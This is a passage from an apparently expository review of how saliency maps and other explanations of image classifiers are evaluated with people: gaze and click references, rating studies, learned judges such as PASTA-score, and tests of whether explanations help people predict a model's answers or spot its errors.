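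Yang and colleagues used a more suitable task, recording the gaze of 62 people as they explained why an object deserved its label. They built the reference from the participants whose gaze patterns were associated with better explanations. They then trained a network to predict such gaze maps and used its predictions for 1,000 new photographs to rank three methods. RISE's maps were closest to the predicted gaze, followed by those of Grad-CAM and then Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's explanations also barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so the human reference and the faithfulness check agree here. They may not agree on another model, and the predicted gaze maps are another possible source of error.

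### Scoring people's clicks against the map

Researchers can also reverse the comparison and score people's answers against the map. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this for six vision transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Two were trained in the ordinary way on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for many later uses.

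The study tests explanations of features inside a model rather than of its final answer. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to the lamps of a traffic light. Participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, along with RISE maps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. They then clicked where they thought it would appear in a new photograph. In a separate task, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the attention checks.

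The score depends on how the map's value at the click ranks among all its pixels. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one clicked, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the map's mean value. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a map's mean value is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 94th percentile scores 0.9 and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level because it corresponds to a click on a pixel of average value. But with the mean at the 70th percentile, random clicks would average 0.40, and this average falls further as the map becomes more concentrated.

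The larger of the two ordinary transformers had the highest score, a median of 86 out of 100. The smaller one scored 80, CLIP and DINOv3 about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 71. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher (rank correlation 0.91). The quirk in the chance level cannot explain this, because it puts concentrated maps at a disadvantage. But the correlation is based on only six models, and both the scores and the measure of concentration come from RISE maps.

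A wrong click may mean that the feature is hard to understand, or that the map is wrong about where the feature is active. Colin and colleagues call the maps only a proxy for the truth, and they rescored all the clicks using maps from HSIC instead of RISE. The models stayed in broadly the same order, so a peculiarity of RISE is unlikely to have produced the ranking, though this check would miss errors common to both methods.

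They chose clicking because an earlier design, in which people pick which of two images activates a feature, let participants score above chance without helpful examples. When they replaced the helpful example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another, instead of the expected 50%. Subtracting these baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks.

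The study also gives some evidence on whether a model is easier to understand when it relies on the regions people look at. Across the six models, agreement with human-attended regions had almost no relation to how well participants located the features (a rank correlation of 0.14), though so few models can't rule out much. Participants' confidence was not a good guide to how well they located features either, since they felt surest when describing those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for clicks.

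## Asking people to rate or choose explanations

To compare a map with marked regions, researchers must decide in advance what a good map would highlight. They can avoid this by showing people the map and asking for their opinion. But those opinions depend on the wording of the question, the instructions and how the map is displayed.

### Scales and forced choices

Each participant rates each explanation on a scale, usually from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings. Ratings can show that every method is poor. But one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4, so researchers sometimes subtract each participant's average rating before comparing explanations.

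In a forced choice, the participant sees two explanations of the same prediction and picks the better one. This way, it doesn't matter whether a participant tends to rate generously or strictly. But the result is only relative, because participants have to pick one even when both explanations are useless. The number of pairs to compare for each photograph also grows quickly, from 15 with six methods to 190 with twenty.

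Zofia Frackowiak's survey for a master's thesis, described by Stefanowski, falls between the two formats. Respondents saw up to six explanations of one prediction, without the names of the methods, and picked the best one or two, or none. Each choice earned points for the method. Across 148 completed surveys, ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. ProtoPNet won for most animals, most clearly for the zebra, panda and tiger, while ACE won for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant. Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those who had never used them preferred ACE, so the overall winner depended partly on who answered.

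The survey also asked which parts of each animal matter most for recognising it. ACE's score correlated most strongly with expecting to see an elephant's trunk, while ProtoPNet's correlated with expecting to see the mouths of hippos and the stripes of tigers and zebras. People apparently chose explanations for their plausibility, meaning that the explanations showed what they already had in mind. ProtoPNet's explanations are also built into the model rather than produced post-hoc, so its lead is not evidence about how to explain an existing network.

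Discussions with pilot participants led Frackowiak to use ten familiar animals, whose features respondents could easily judge. The methods' maps also looked so different that they confused people in the pilots, so she redrew them all in one style, with a coloured outline and stronger highlighting. Stefanowski recommends running at least a small pilot for any such study and including extra questions that help to check the answers.

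### What the question measures

Suppose a participant sees the map from the wolf and husky classifier, which highlights the snow behind a "wolf". They could reasonably give the map a 5 for being easy to understand, but they would give it a 1 for fitting the animal. If asked whether they trust the explanation, they might answer 1 because the classifier is obviously bad, or 5 because the map shows this. None of these ratings shows whether the classifier really used the snow.

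Instructions can change the meaning of a rating even more than the question does. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) used the mean opinion score, a measure from television and video testing that averages ratings on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". They distorted 300 photographs with noise, blur or changes in brightness, then made three maps of each, one each with Grad-CAM, FEM and MLFEM. Thirty-one people aged 18 to 29 each spent more than five hours rating the 900 maps, with 20 seconds per map. The screen also showed the correct class and the model's answer.

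Under the rules given to participants, a good map highlighted the relevant object when the model was right and something outside the true object when the model was wrong. A map that highlighted the true object when the model was wrong was bad. But models also make mistakes while using the right part of the picture. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf because of its pointed ears, a faithful map highlights the ears, and participants following the rules would have to give it a low rating.

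| Model's answer | Grad-CAM | FEM | MLFEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.92 | 2.94 | 3.24 |
| Wrong | 2.09 | 1.96 | 1.93 |

These averages exclude two participants whose ratings were far from everyone else's. Yu and colleagues conclude that MLFEM explains correct answers best and Grad-CAM explains wrong answers best. The rating rules may account for much of this result. FEM and MLFEM ignore the class score, so they probably highlight whatever is conspicuous. Under the rules, such explanations get high ratings when the model is right and low ratings when it is wrong. Whether the model was right changed the average by 0.8 to 1.3 points, more than the largest difference between methods, which was about 0.3.

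Yu and colleagues also compared the ratings with the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, and found rank correlations of 0.44 for deletion and 0.61 for insertion. They interpret these as limited agreement between people and automatic measures. But for deletion, a smaller area is better, so a positive correlation means the maps people liked tended to do worse on the test. The model's confidence may explain both correlations. When a model is confident, both areas tend to be large. Its answers are also more often correct, and people gave higher ratings to maps for correct answers.

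### What raters forgive

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tested how closely people's ratings of explanations match scores from comparing those explanations with human references. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate Grad-CAM maps of 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Participants rated from 1 to 10 "how good" the AI was at explaining the animal. The researchers then scored the same maps against a plain outline of the animal and against a graded mask, which combined the areas that ten other people had marked as most relevant.

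The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the graded-mask scores and at 0.27 with the outline scores. The graded mask probably does better because people care more about some parts of the animal than others, especially the face, while an outline weights every part equally. Even so, the graded-mask scores account for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings.

Some of the rest came from consistent biases. No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps scored very badly against both references. Most of these maps highlighted only one animal in a photograph that contained more than one. Participants also rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the relation between rating and measured error differed between the two methods.

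Mohseni and colleagues found that people were stricter about maps that missed part of the animal than about maps that included background. The slope of the line relating error to rating was −0.31 for missing parts and −0.12 for extra background. The background slope would also be shallow if the background errors were all small, so this result alone is not conclusive. An experiment on how maps are displayed found the same bias more directly.

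### How the display changes the judgement

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) showed people the same Grad-CAM maps in three ways. A heatmap gave every pixel a colour, a contour plot drew lines through points of equal value, and a mask showed or hid each pixel. Each of the 90 participants saw only one kind of display. In each of 60 trials, they saw nine versions of one map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and selected every version they thought captured the object faithfully.

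Participants accepted more versions when the map extended well beyond the object (3.6 of nine on average) than when it covered only part of the object (2.4), even though their instructions said that a good map should be largely limited to the object. The number also varied with the display. For maps that extended too far, participants accepted 4.2 versions as contours, 3.9 as heatmaps and 2.6 as masks. The fairest comparison is between contours and masks because their versions used the same range of cut-offs.

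Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use the extra detail to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask doesn't allow. In one example, the map of a polar bear was bright at both ends of the body and dark in the middle. One participant accepted six of the heatmaps, and another accepted only three of the masks, in which the bear seemed cut in two. The type of display made little difference when a map missed the object almost entirely, but it mattered more as the fit improved. An increase of 0.1 in IoU added about 0.9 accepted versions for contours, 0.8 for heatmaps and 0.4 for masks.

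These results complicate comparisons between methods, because if people forgive extra background, a method can earn better ratings by highlighting more of the picture, whether or not the model used it. A study can match the highlighted area by showing the same share of pixels from every method, such as the top 15%. Müller and colleagues did something similar when they kept the top 5% of each map to compare it with gaze. Matching the area removes the advantage of highlighting more, but it also hides how much each method originally highlighted. If a model relied on a small logo, a map that correctly highlights only the logo has to be padded with pixels that hardly mattered. A study could collect ratings for both the original and the matched maps and check whether the ranking of methods changes.

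The problem is most serious when a new method changes how the explanation looks. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) give credit to whole shapes, such as a small circle or a long band, instead of pixels or superpixels. They report that users preferred the results to standard maps. Users may find shapes easier to read, but without matched displays the preference could also come from the outlines or the size of the highlighted area.

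### PASTA and a score that predicts ratings

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) presents PASTA, the largest collection of such ratings. It covers 1,000 images from four datasets, which include everyday objects, indoor scenes and monuments. Twenty explanation methods, applied to seven kinds of classifier, produced 21,100 explanations. Five people answered six questions about each explanation, giving 633,000 ratings in total. The full group of raters was 24 people in India aged 19 to 37, who were trained in deep learning and explanation methods and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion.

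Fourteen of the methods produce maps, among them LIME, SHAP (which uses Shapley values), Grad-CAM and eight methods related to Grad-CAM. The other six explain a prediction through named concepts, such as "wheel" or "pointed arch". These six work on models that first estimate which concepts are present and then choose a class. Raters generally preferred maps to lists of concepts.

Raters did not always separate the qualities that the six questions were meant to measure. One question asked whether the explanation was consistent with how the rater would explain the class, and another asked whether it could be trusted. For a given method, the average answers to these two questions rarely differed by more than 0.02. Raters seem to have treated trusting an explanation as agreeing with it. They did distinguish both from clarity, giving explanations an average of 3.46 for being easy to understand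 but only 2.83 for matching how they would explain the class.

The ratings also depended heavily on the classifier. The table gives the average answer to the question about fit for three networks.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |

Grad-CAM ranked first of these four on ResNet50 and last on the other two. EigenCAM did well on all three, although it only extracts the dominant pattern in a late layer's activity and does not use the score of the class it is supposed to explain. As with MLFEM, raters can like a method's explanations even if they don't address why the model chose this class.

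Kazmierczak and colleagues used the ratings to train an automatic judge, the PASTA-score. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text, converts the explanation into a list of numbers. For a map, its input is the photograph with the map drawn over it. For a concept-based explanation, its input is a sentence listing the main concepts.
2. The program adds the name of the predicted class, also in numerical form.
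3. A small network uses all these numbers to predict the most common of the five human ratings.

Only the small network learns from the ratings. If $m$ stands for the human ratings and $\hat m$ for the predictions, training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_s(m,\hat m) + \beta L_{\text{mse}}(m,\hat m) + \gamma L_r(m,\hat m)$$

The first term penalises predictions whose overall pattern differs from that of the ratings, the second penalises squared errors, and the third penalises pairs of explanations in the wrong order. Their weights are 1, 0.001 and 0.01.

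Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on images and combinations of method and classifier that were not in the training set. Because they split the data by these 46 combinations rather than by the 20 methods, the training set could include Grad-CAM maps of one network while the test set included Grad-CAM maps of another. This makes the test easier than one on a new method. The table shows rank correlations with the most common human rating for one of the two best versions of the score.

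| Question | PASTA-score | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fits how I would explain the class | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Understandable to people of any background | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Change after a slight alteration of the image | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Change after a strong alteration of the image | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The human figures are somewhat too high because each rater's own answer helped determine the most common rating, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. The score roughly predicts whether people will find an explanation plausible, but it is poor at predicting whether they will find it clear. It could help screen many methods, but it can't replace raters when the differences are small.

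### What an automatic judge inherits

The PASTA-score uses only the picture, the map and the class name, so two classifiers that rely on different evidence get the same score if their maps look the same. At best, the score predicts the ratings that the raters would have given, including their mistakes.

Kazmierczak and colleagues demonstrated the effect by building the score into RISE. They replaced the class score $S_{\text{class}}$, which normally weights each random mask, with

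$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)S_{\text{class}}$$

The method is ordinary RISE when $\lambda = 0$ and uses only the predicted rating when $\lambda = 1$. For one photograph, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. For another, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness barely changed. At $\lambda = 1$ the maps began to highlight some areas without good reason and leave out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting neglects the model's behaviour. They also noticed that the score favours large highlighted areas, a bias that Zhao and colleagues found in people.

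The raters' background also affects the score. A score based on 24 trained young adults in one country may not predict the opinions of radiologists or of people who have never seen an explanation map. Once developers tune their methods to a score, the methods produce explanations with these biases.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, without training on ratings of explanations. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used one to score the written explanations that four multimodal models gave for their own image classifications. The judge, a version of GPT-5, received the photograph, the possible classes and the explanation, and scored nine qualities of the explanation from 1 to 5. Three researchers scored a sample of 192 of the 4,608 explanations, and two of them scored each one independently.

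The judge's rank correlation with the average human score was above 0.6 for six of the nine qualities, including 0.73 for readability and 0.66 for naming features that distinguish the class from the alternatives. The correlation was only 0.38 for whether every claim in the explanation was visible in the photograph, and 0.23 for whether the explanation counted things correctly. The low correlation for visibility may partly reflect a lack of variation, since most explanations scored above 4. The problem with counting is more serious, because a second language model's counting scores for the same explanations had a correlation of just 0.17 with the first judge's.

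The judge is thus better at assessing how an explanation reads than whether it is accurate, even for facts that anyone could check by looking at the picture. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did not analyse how well the three researchers agreed, so it isn't clear how much better a judge could do. Neither the judge nor the researchers could see how the models reached their answers, so both could give a high score to a reason that was well written but invented.

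### Agreement between raters

Ratings are of little use if they depend mainly on who gives them, so researchers usually report how well raters agree. Krippendorff's alpha, $1 - D_o/D_e$, can measure agreement between people's ratings as well as between rankings of methods. For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same map, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set.

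In this invented example, raters A and B judge two sets of four maps:

| Set | Rater A | Rater B | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of varied quality | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Maps of similar quality | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 5, 4 | 0.5 | 0.43 | −0.17 |

In both sets, the raters agree exactly on two maps and differ by one point on the other two, so $D_o$ is 0.5 each time. The ratings in the first set range from 1 to 5, so a one-point difference is small by comparison. In the second set, nearly every rating is a 4, so two ratings picked at random would differ less on average than two ratings of the same map. A low alpha can therefore mean either that the raters disagree or that the maps are too alike for the ratings to separate them.

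A high alpha shows that raters apply the same standard, but that standard may be unrelated to the model. Suppose a classifier relies on the snow in a photo of a husky, but an explanation method always outlines the animal. If both raters give the method's map of the husky a 5 and a map of the snow a 1, alpha is 1, even though both prefer the map that is wrong about the classifier.

In PASTA, Kazmierczak and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a similar statistic that also treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. On the question about fit, raters' agreement with the most common answer averaged 0.85. Yet the ratings' correlations with four versions of a faithfulness measure, each of which altered parts of the image in a different way, were all between −0.07 and 0.11. Such measures are often unreliable for single images, which may have weakened the correlations. But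 the correlations should still have been stronger if raters could recognise a faithful map by looking at it.

### When ratings are the right measure

Some goals are matters of opinion. Users are the best authority on whether they can read a map, whether they prefer contours to colours, and whether they are satisfied with the explanations they get. Deletion tests cannot measure these things. Kazmierczak and colleagues argue that people cannot act on an explanation they don't understand, however faithful it is. They regard ratings as a complement to faithfulness measures.

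The argument is sound if the researcher reports high ratings as satisfaction or readability, but not if they present the highly rated method as a better account of the model. Mohseni and colleagues cite one study in which unfaithful explanations led people to accept wrong predictions, and another in which misleading explanations increased trust among experts in law and criminal justice.

A safer procedure is to check the maps against the model first and then use ratings to choose among the methods that pass. Even the highest-rated method may not help anyone predict the model's answers or catch its errors. Finding out requires testing how well people do those tasks with its maps.

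## Testing whether explanations help people predict or check a model

Researchers test whether people learn anything from an explanation by giving them a task with a right answer. In a prediction test, participants study examples of a model's answers and then predict its answers for new images. In an error-detection test, they see one of the model's answers and decide whether it is correct. Researchers then compare the scores of participants who saw explanations with the scores of those who did not.

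### What a fair test needs

The classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies relied on snow. If the maps on the training examples kept highlighting snow, a participant could predict that the classifier would call a husky in a snowy field a wolf, even though the new photograph comes without a map.

Maps on the new photographs could reveal the classifier's answer. Colin and colleagues, whose utility ratio compares people's accuracy with and without explanations, imagine a method that only encodes that answer, for example by tinting the picture red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Participants would predict every answer correctly without understanding how the classifier works.

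An error-detection test has to show participants the explanation, because they use it to judge the classifier's answer. But they may ignore it, since anyone who can recognise a husky can reject the answer "wolf" without looking at it. Prior knowledge also distorts prediction tests. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, people can predict 95% of its answers by correctly naming the animal. Colin and colleagues therefore chose images of wolves and huskies so that the classifier got about half of them wrong, which made naming the animal no better than guessing.

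Some participants should also see a control explanation that contains no information about the model, because any overlay might make people look more carefully. If these participants do as well as those who see real maps, the content of the maps made no difference. Each participant should see only one kind of explanation, as in Colin and colleagues' study, so that researchers don't mistake improvement from practice for a benefit of the explanation.

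### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 for each of three tasks, in eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw maps from different explanation methods, one saw the control explanation and one saw no explanation. Participants completed three rounds, each with five training examples and seven test images, and could look back at the examples during the test.

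The wolf and husky task tested whether people could discover a bias, in this case the classifier's reliance on the background. The leaf task tested whether they could discover an unfamiliar strategy. People cannot tell the two plant families in this task apart by leaf shape, so they had to notice cues such as the veins or the edge. The fox task tested whether they could understand a good classifier's failures. The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images were ones it got wrong.

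Without explanations, participants predicted 62% of the classifier's answers for wolves and huskies, 75% for leaves and 60% for foxes. The table gives each method's utility over all three rounds, and a utility of 1 means no improvement. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
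| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 means that accuracy rose from 62% to 82%, a large gain for 15 examples. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly with wolves and huskies. For leaves, the significant gains came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped with foxes. The best method depended on the task, perhaps because a coarse map is enough to show reliance on the background but cannot pick out the veins of a leaf.

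The control explanation makes it unlikely that extra attention produced Grad-CAM's gain. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control group scored below 1 on the first task. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference was small and the control group scored slightly above 1 on leaves.

They also examined why the maps failed with foxes. The maps were about as faithful and as simple as those for the other tasks, judging by deletion scores and by how far the maps could be compressed as image files. But they highlighted very similar-looking regions in kit foxes and red foxes. A map that highlights the ears of both animals does not show what about the ears mattered.

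This account is plausible, but a comparison of three tasks cannot confirm it, and the tasks also differed in other ways. The wolf classifier had one fault that a person could describe, while the fox classifier's mistakes may not have followed any rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

### Learning from similar images

Most classifiers have no single obvious fault. In *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, Alqaraawi (2022) tested a more ordinary classifier, a version of VGG-16 that recognises 20 kinds of object. The thesis also includes an experiment on keypoint markers in a camera app. Participants in the explanation-map experiments had degrees in computing or engineering, and most earned a bonus for each correct answer.

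In a pilot, 20 people browsed a large collection of images with the model's results and then predicted its answers for ten new images. Those who saw saliency maps were right 67% of the time, and those who didn't were right 65% of the time. Participants explored the collection in such different ways that the comparison meant little, so Alqaraawi then gave everyone in a group the same examples.

The first online study had 64 participants and 12 test images. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 examples in which the model had found an object correctly, missed it or reported one that was not there. They then predicted whether the model would find an object, such as a horse, in the test image. Half of the participants also saw maps for the examples, but nobody saw a map for the test image. The maps made no significant difference. The model's score for the test image mattered much more.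 Participants got 9.2 of the 12 predictions right for images with high scores and 6.5 for images with medium scores.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues published their next study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, in 2020. This time they chose examples that the network represented similarly to the test image, hoping people would learn more by comparing similar pictures. Another 64 participants made predictions for 14 images of cats, horses and things the model mistook for them. People who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and was less than one extra correct answer per person. Showing the model's scores for the examples had no significant effect.

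The model reported the animal in ten of the 14 images, correctly in six and wrongly in four, and missed it in the other four. Someone who always predicted that the model would report the animal would have been right 71% of the time, more often than either group. Participants did not know the mix of images, so they had no reason to answer this way, but the comparison shows that they had learned little about the model's mistakes. They predicted 79% of its correct answers, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

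Participants also overestimated the model, expecting it to be correct on 67% of the images when it was correct on 43%. Alqaraawi suggests that people answered the easier question of whether they could see a cat themselves, instead of whether the model would detect one.

The maps did change what participants noticed. When participants were asked which features the model was sensitive to, things that a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, made up 84% of answers from people with maps and 55% from people without them, who more often mentioned colour, background or image quality. This may be a drawback as well as a benefit. If a model fails on dark photographs, no particular group of pixels is responsible, so a map may draw attention away from the real cause.

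### Maps that give away the score

Alqaraawi suspected that learning from a few examples was too hard for any explanation to help much, so in the last study, 144 participants saw a map of the test image itself. One of six groups saw the output of an edge detector as a control. The other five each saw maps from a different method: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and two forms of occlusion. Participants estimated the model's score for an image on a five-level scale, first without the map and then with it.

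Accuracy rose from 17% without a map to 30% with one. Guessing would give 20%. But accuracy rose significantly in all six groups, including the one that saw only edges, so at least some of the gain must have come from a second look, from practice or from seeing outlines.

The edge detector stopped helping when Alqaraawi switched to adversarial images. These are copies with changes that are too small for people to notice but that made the model give the animal a very low score. The edges looked the same as before, so participants had no sign that anything had changed. The occlusion method that covers rectangles of several sizes helped the most, followed by LRP and Grad-CAM.

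LRP's results illustrate how a visible map can reveal an answer. The method passes the class score back through the network, one layer at a time. As Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, describe the basic rule, a neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons $j$ below it according to how much each contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

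Here $a_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the colours in the map reflect the size of the score. In Alqaraawi's study, LRP maps for the adversarial images were mostly blue, the colour for evidence against the class. Participants could infer a low score from the colour without learning which features the model used.

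Another question was which part of the animal would lower the score the most if it were covered. Only one method beat the edge detector on the ordinary images. It covers the head, the legs and other named parts in turn and colours each according to the change in the score, so its map displays the answer. Such a map would be useful to a developer who needs to know which part matters most, but a correct answer in this test only shows that the participant could read the map.

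### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied whether explanations help people notice when a model is wrong. Across 19 studies of 50 participants each, it compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers with built-in explanations: ProtoPNet, BagNet (which adds up evidence from small regions of the image) and ProtoTree (which uses prototypes in a series of yes-or-no decisions). Many of the images came from a collection of 200 bird species, which few participants could have identified on their own.

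In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers to the same image, without class names, and had to pick the correct answer. The table shows the results for birds.

| Explanation | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Four-way choice, model right | Four-way choice, model wrong |
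|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 71% | 26% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% | 32% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% | Not tested |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning people look for reasons to believe an answer they have already seen. The study had no group without explanations, so the results cannot show whether the explanations made people more trusting or whether people would have accepted most predictions anyway.

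In the four-way choice, participants were right about 40% of the time overall, compared with 25% for guessing. They did much better when the model was right. With Grad-CAM, their accuracy fell to chance when the model was wrong. This does not mean that the maps were unfaithful, because participants had to identify the correct class using maps from a model that had predicted another class.

Asking people which of the four answers the model chose is a fairer test of whether the maps describe the model. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants identified the model's choice 69% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. The maps therefore conveyed something about the model's choice, even when they could not help people correct it.

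BagNet's results on the same question show that a faithful explanation can still be hard to read. The model adds up the values in each class's map and chooses the class with the highest total, so participants only had to find the most strongly coloured of the four maps they saw. They did this 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong. The maps show exactly how BagNet chooses, but they looked too similar for people to compare their totals by eye.

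Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree after participants in their pilots found them overwhelming. ProtoTree takes up to ten decisions to classify a bird, but participants had to make only the last two. Colin and colleagues object to adapting explanations this way because an explanation's complexity affects how useful it is. Participants might have scored even lower with the original versions.

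Participants nevertheless valued explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over a model with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2% for medium-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. The choice was hypothetical, but it is concerning that people would give up the most accuracy where mistakes are most dangerous, since the explanations rarely helped them spot mistakes.

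Nguyen and colleagues also tested error detection in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). According to Kim and colleagues, the participants used explanations to decide whether a model's predictions were correct. Kim and colleagues preferred to offer four answers because someone inclined to believe the model can accept a single prediction, but has to compare the explanations when there are several.

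### Three methods and three kinds of score

Ratings, task performance and automatic scores can each favour a different method. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) measured all three for Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from only one method.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw three images of one class, such as ostriches, with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier would recognise, then said which of six more images it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in both the maps and the classifier.

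| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which the method was best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. The confidence intervals make it unlikely that satisfaction with LIME or Guided Backpropagation differs from satisfaction with Grad-CAM by more than about a third of a point. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two methods, and significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided Backpropagation had the best results on most of the automatic scores, even though its maps barely change when researchers randomise a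 network's weights.

Grad-CAM's advantage was only two or three percentage points. The study had no control explanation and no group without maps, so it ranks the three methods but doesn't show that any of them helped.

### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

Automatic scores would save researchers a lot of time and money if they could predict how well people perform with an explanation, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Colin and colleagues compared utility with deletion scores and found a weak relation, which may even have been negative. For wolves and leaves, some of the methods that did best on the deletion test were among the least useful.

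Localisation scores, which measure how well a map picks out the object, have done no better. Kim and colleagues found that three such scores had almost no correlation with people's confidence in predictions explained by Grad-CAM, and no meaningful relation to people's choices in the four-way task. Kares and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues as finding that localisation scores did not indicate how well people could judge whether predictions were correct.

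Kares and colleagues' own results are more mixed. For each method, they tested whether participants estimated the classifier's accuracy better on classes whose maps had better automatic scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but not for Grad-CAM. Better localisation went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, but not for LIME. In several other cases, better scores went with worse estimates. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, participants' estimates were worse on classes whose maps were more stable under small changes to the image.

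These relations are hard to interpret because there were only 12 classes. If the classifier recognises nearly every ostrich and gives "ostrich" very high scores, those scores would affect the deletion test, and participants who tend to trust classifiers would estimate its accuracy well even if they ignored the maps. Seven scores and three methods also meant 21 separate tests, about one of which should be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

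Faithfulness still matters despite the weak correlations. Colin and colleagues argue that a useful explanation must be faithful enough to convey the right rule and simple enough for people to grasp it. Among moderately faithful methods, differences in readability may matter more than further gains in faithfulness. A very unfaithful map could mislead people badly, so the deletion test is still useful for ruling methods out, but a better deletion score is not evidence that people will understand the model better.

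### Naming the object and guessing the class

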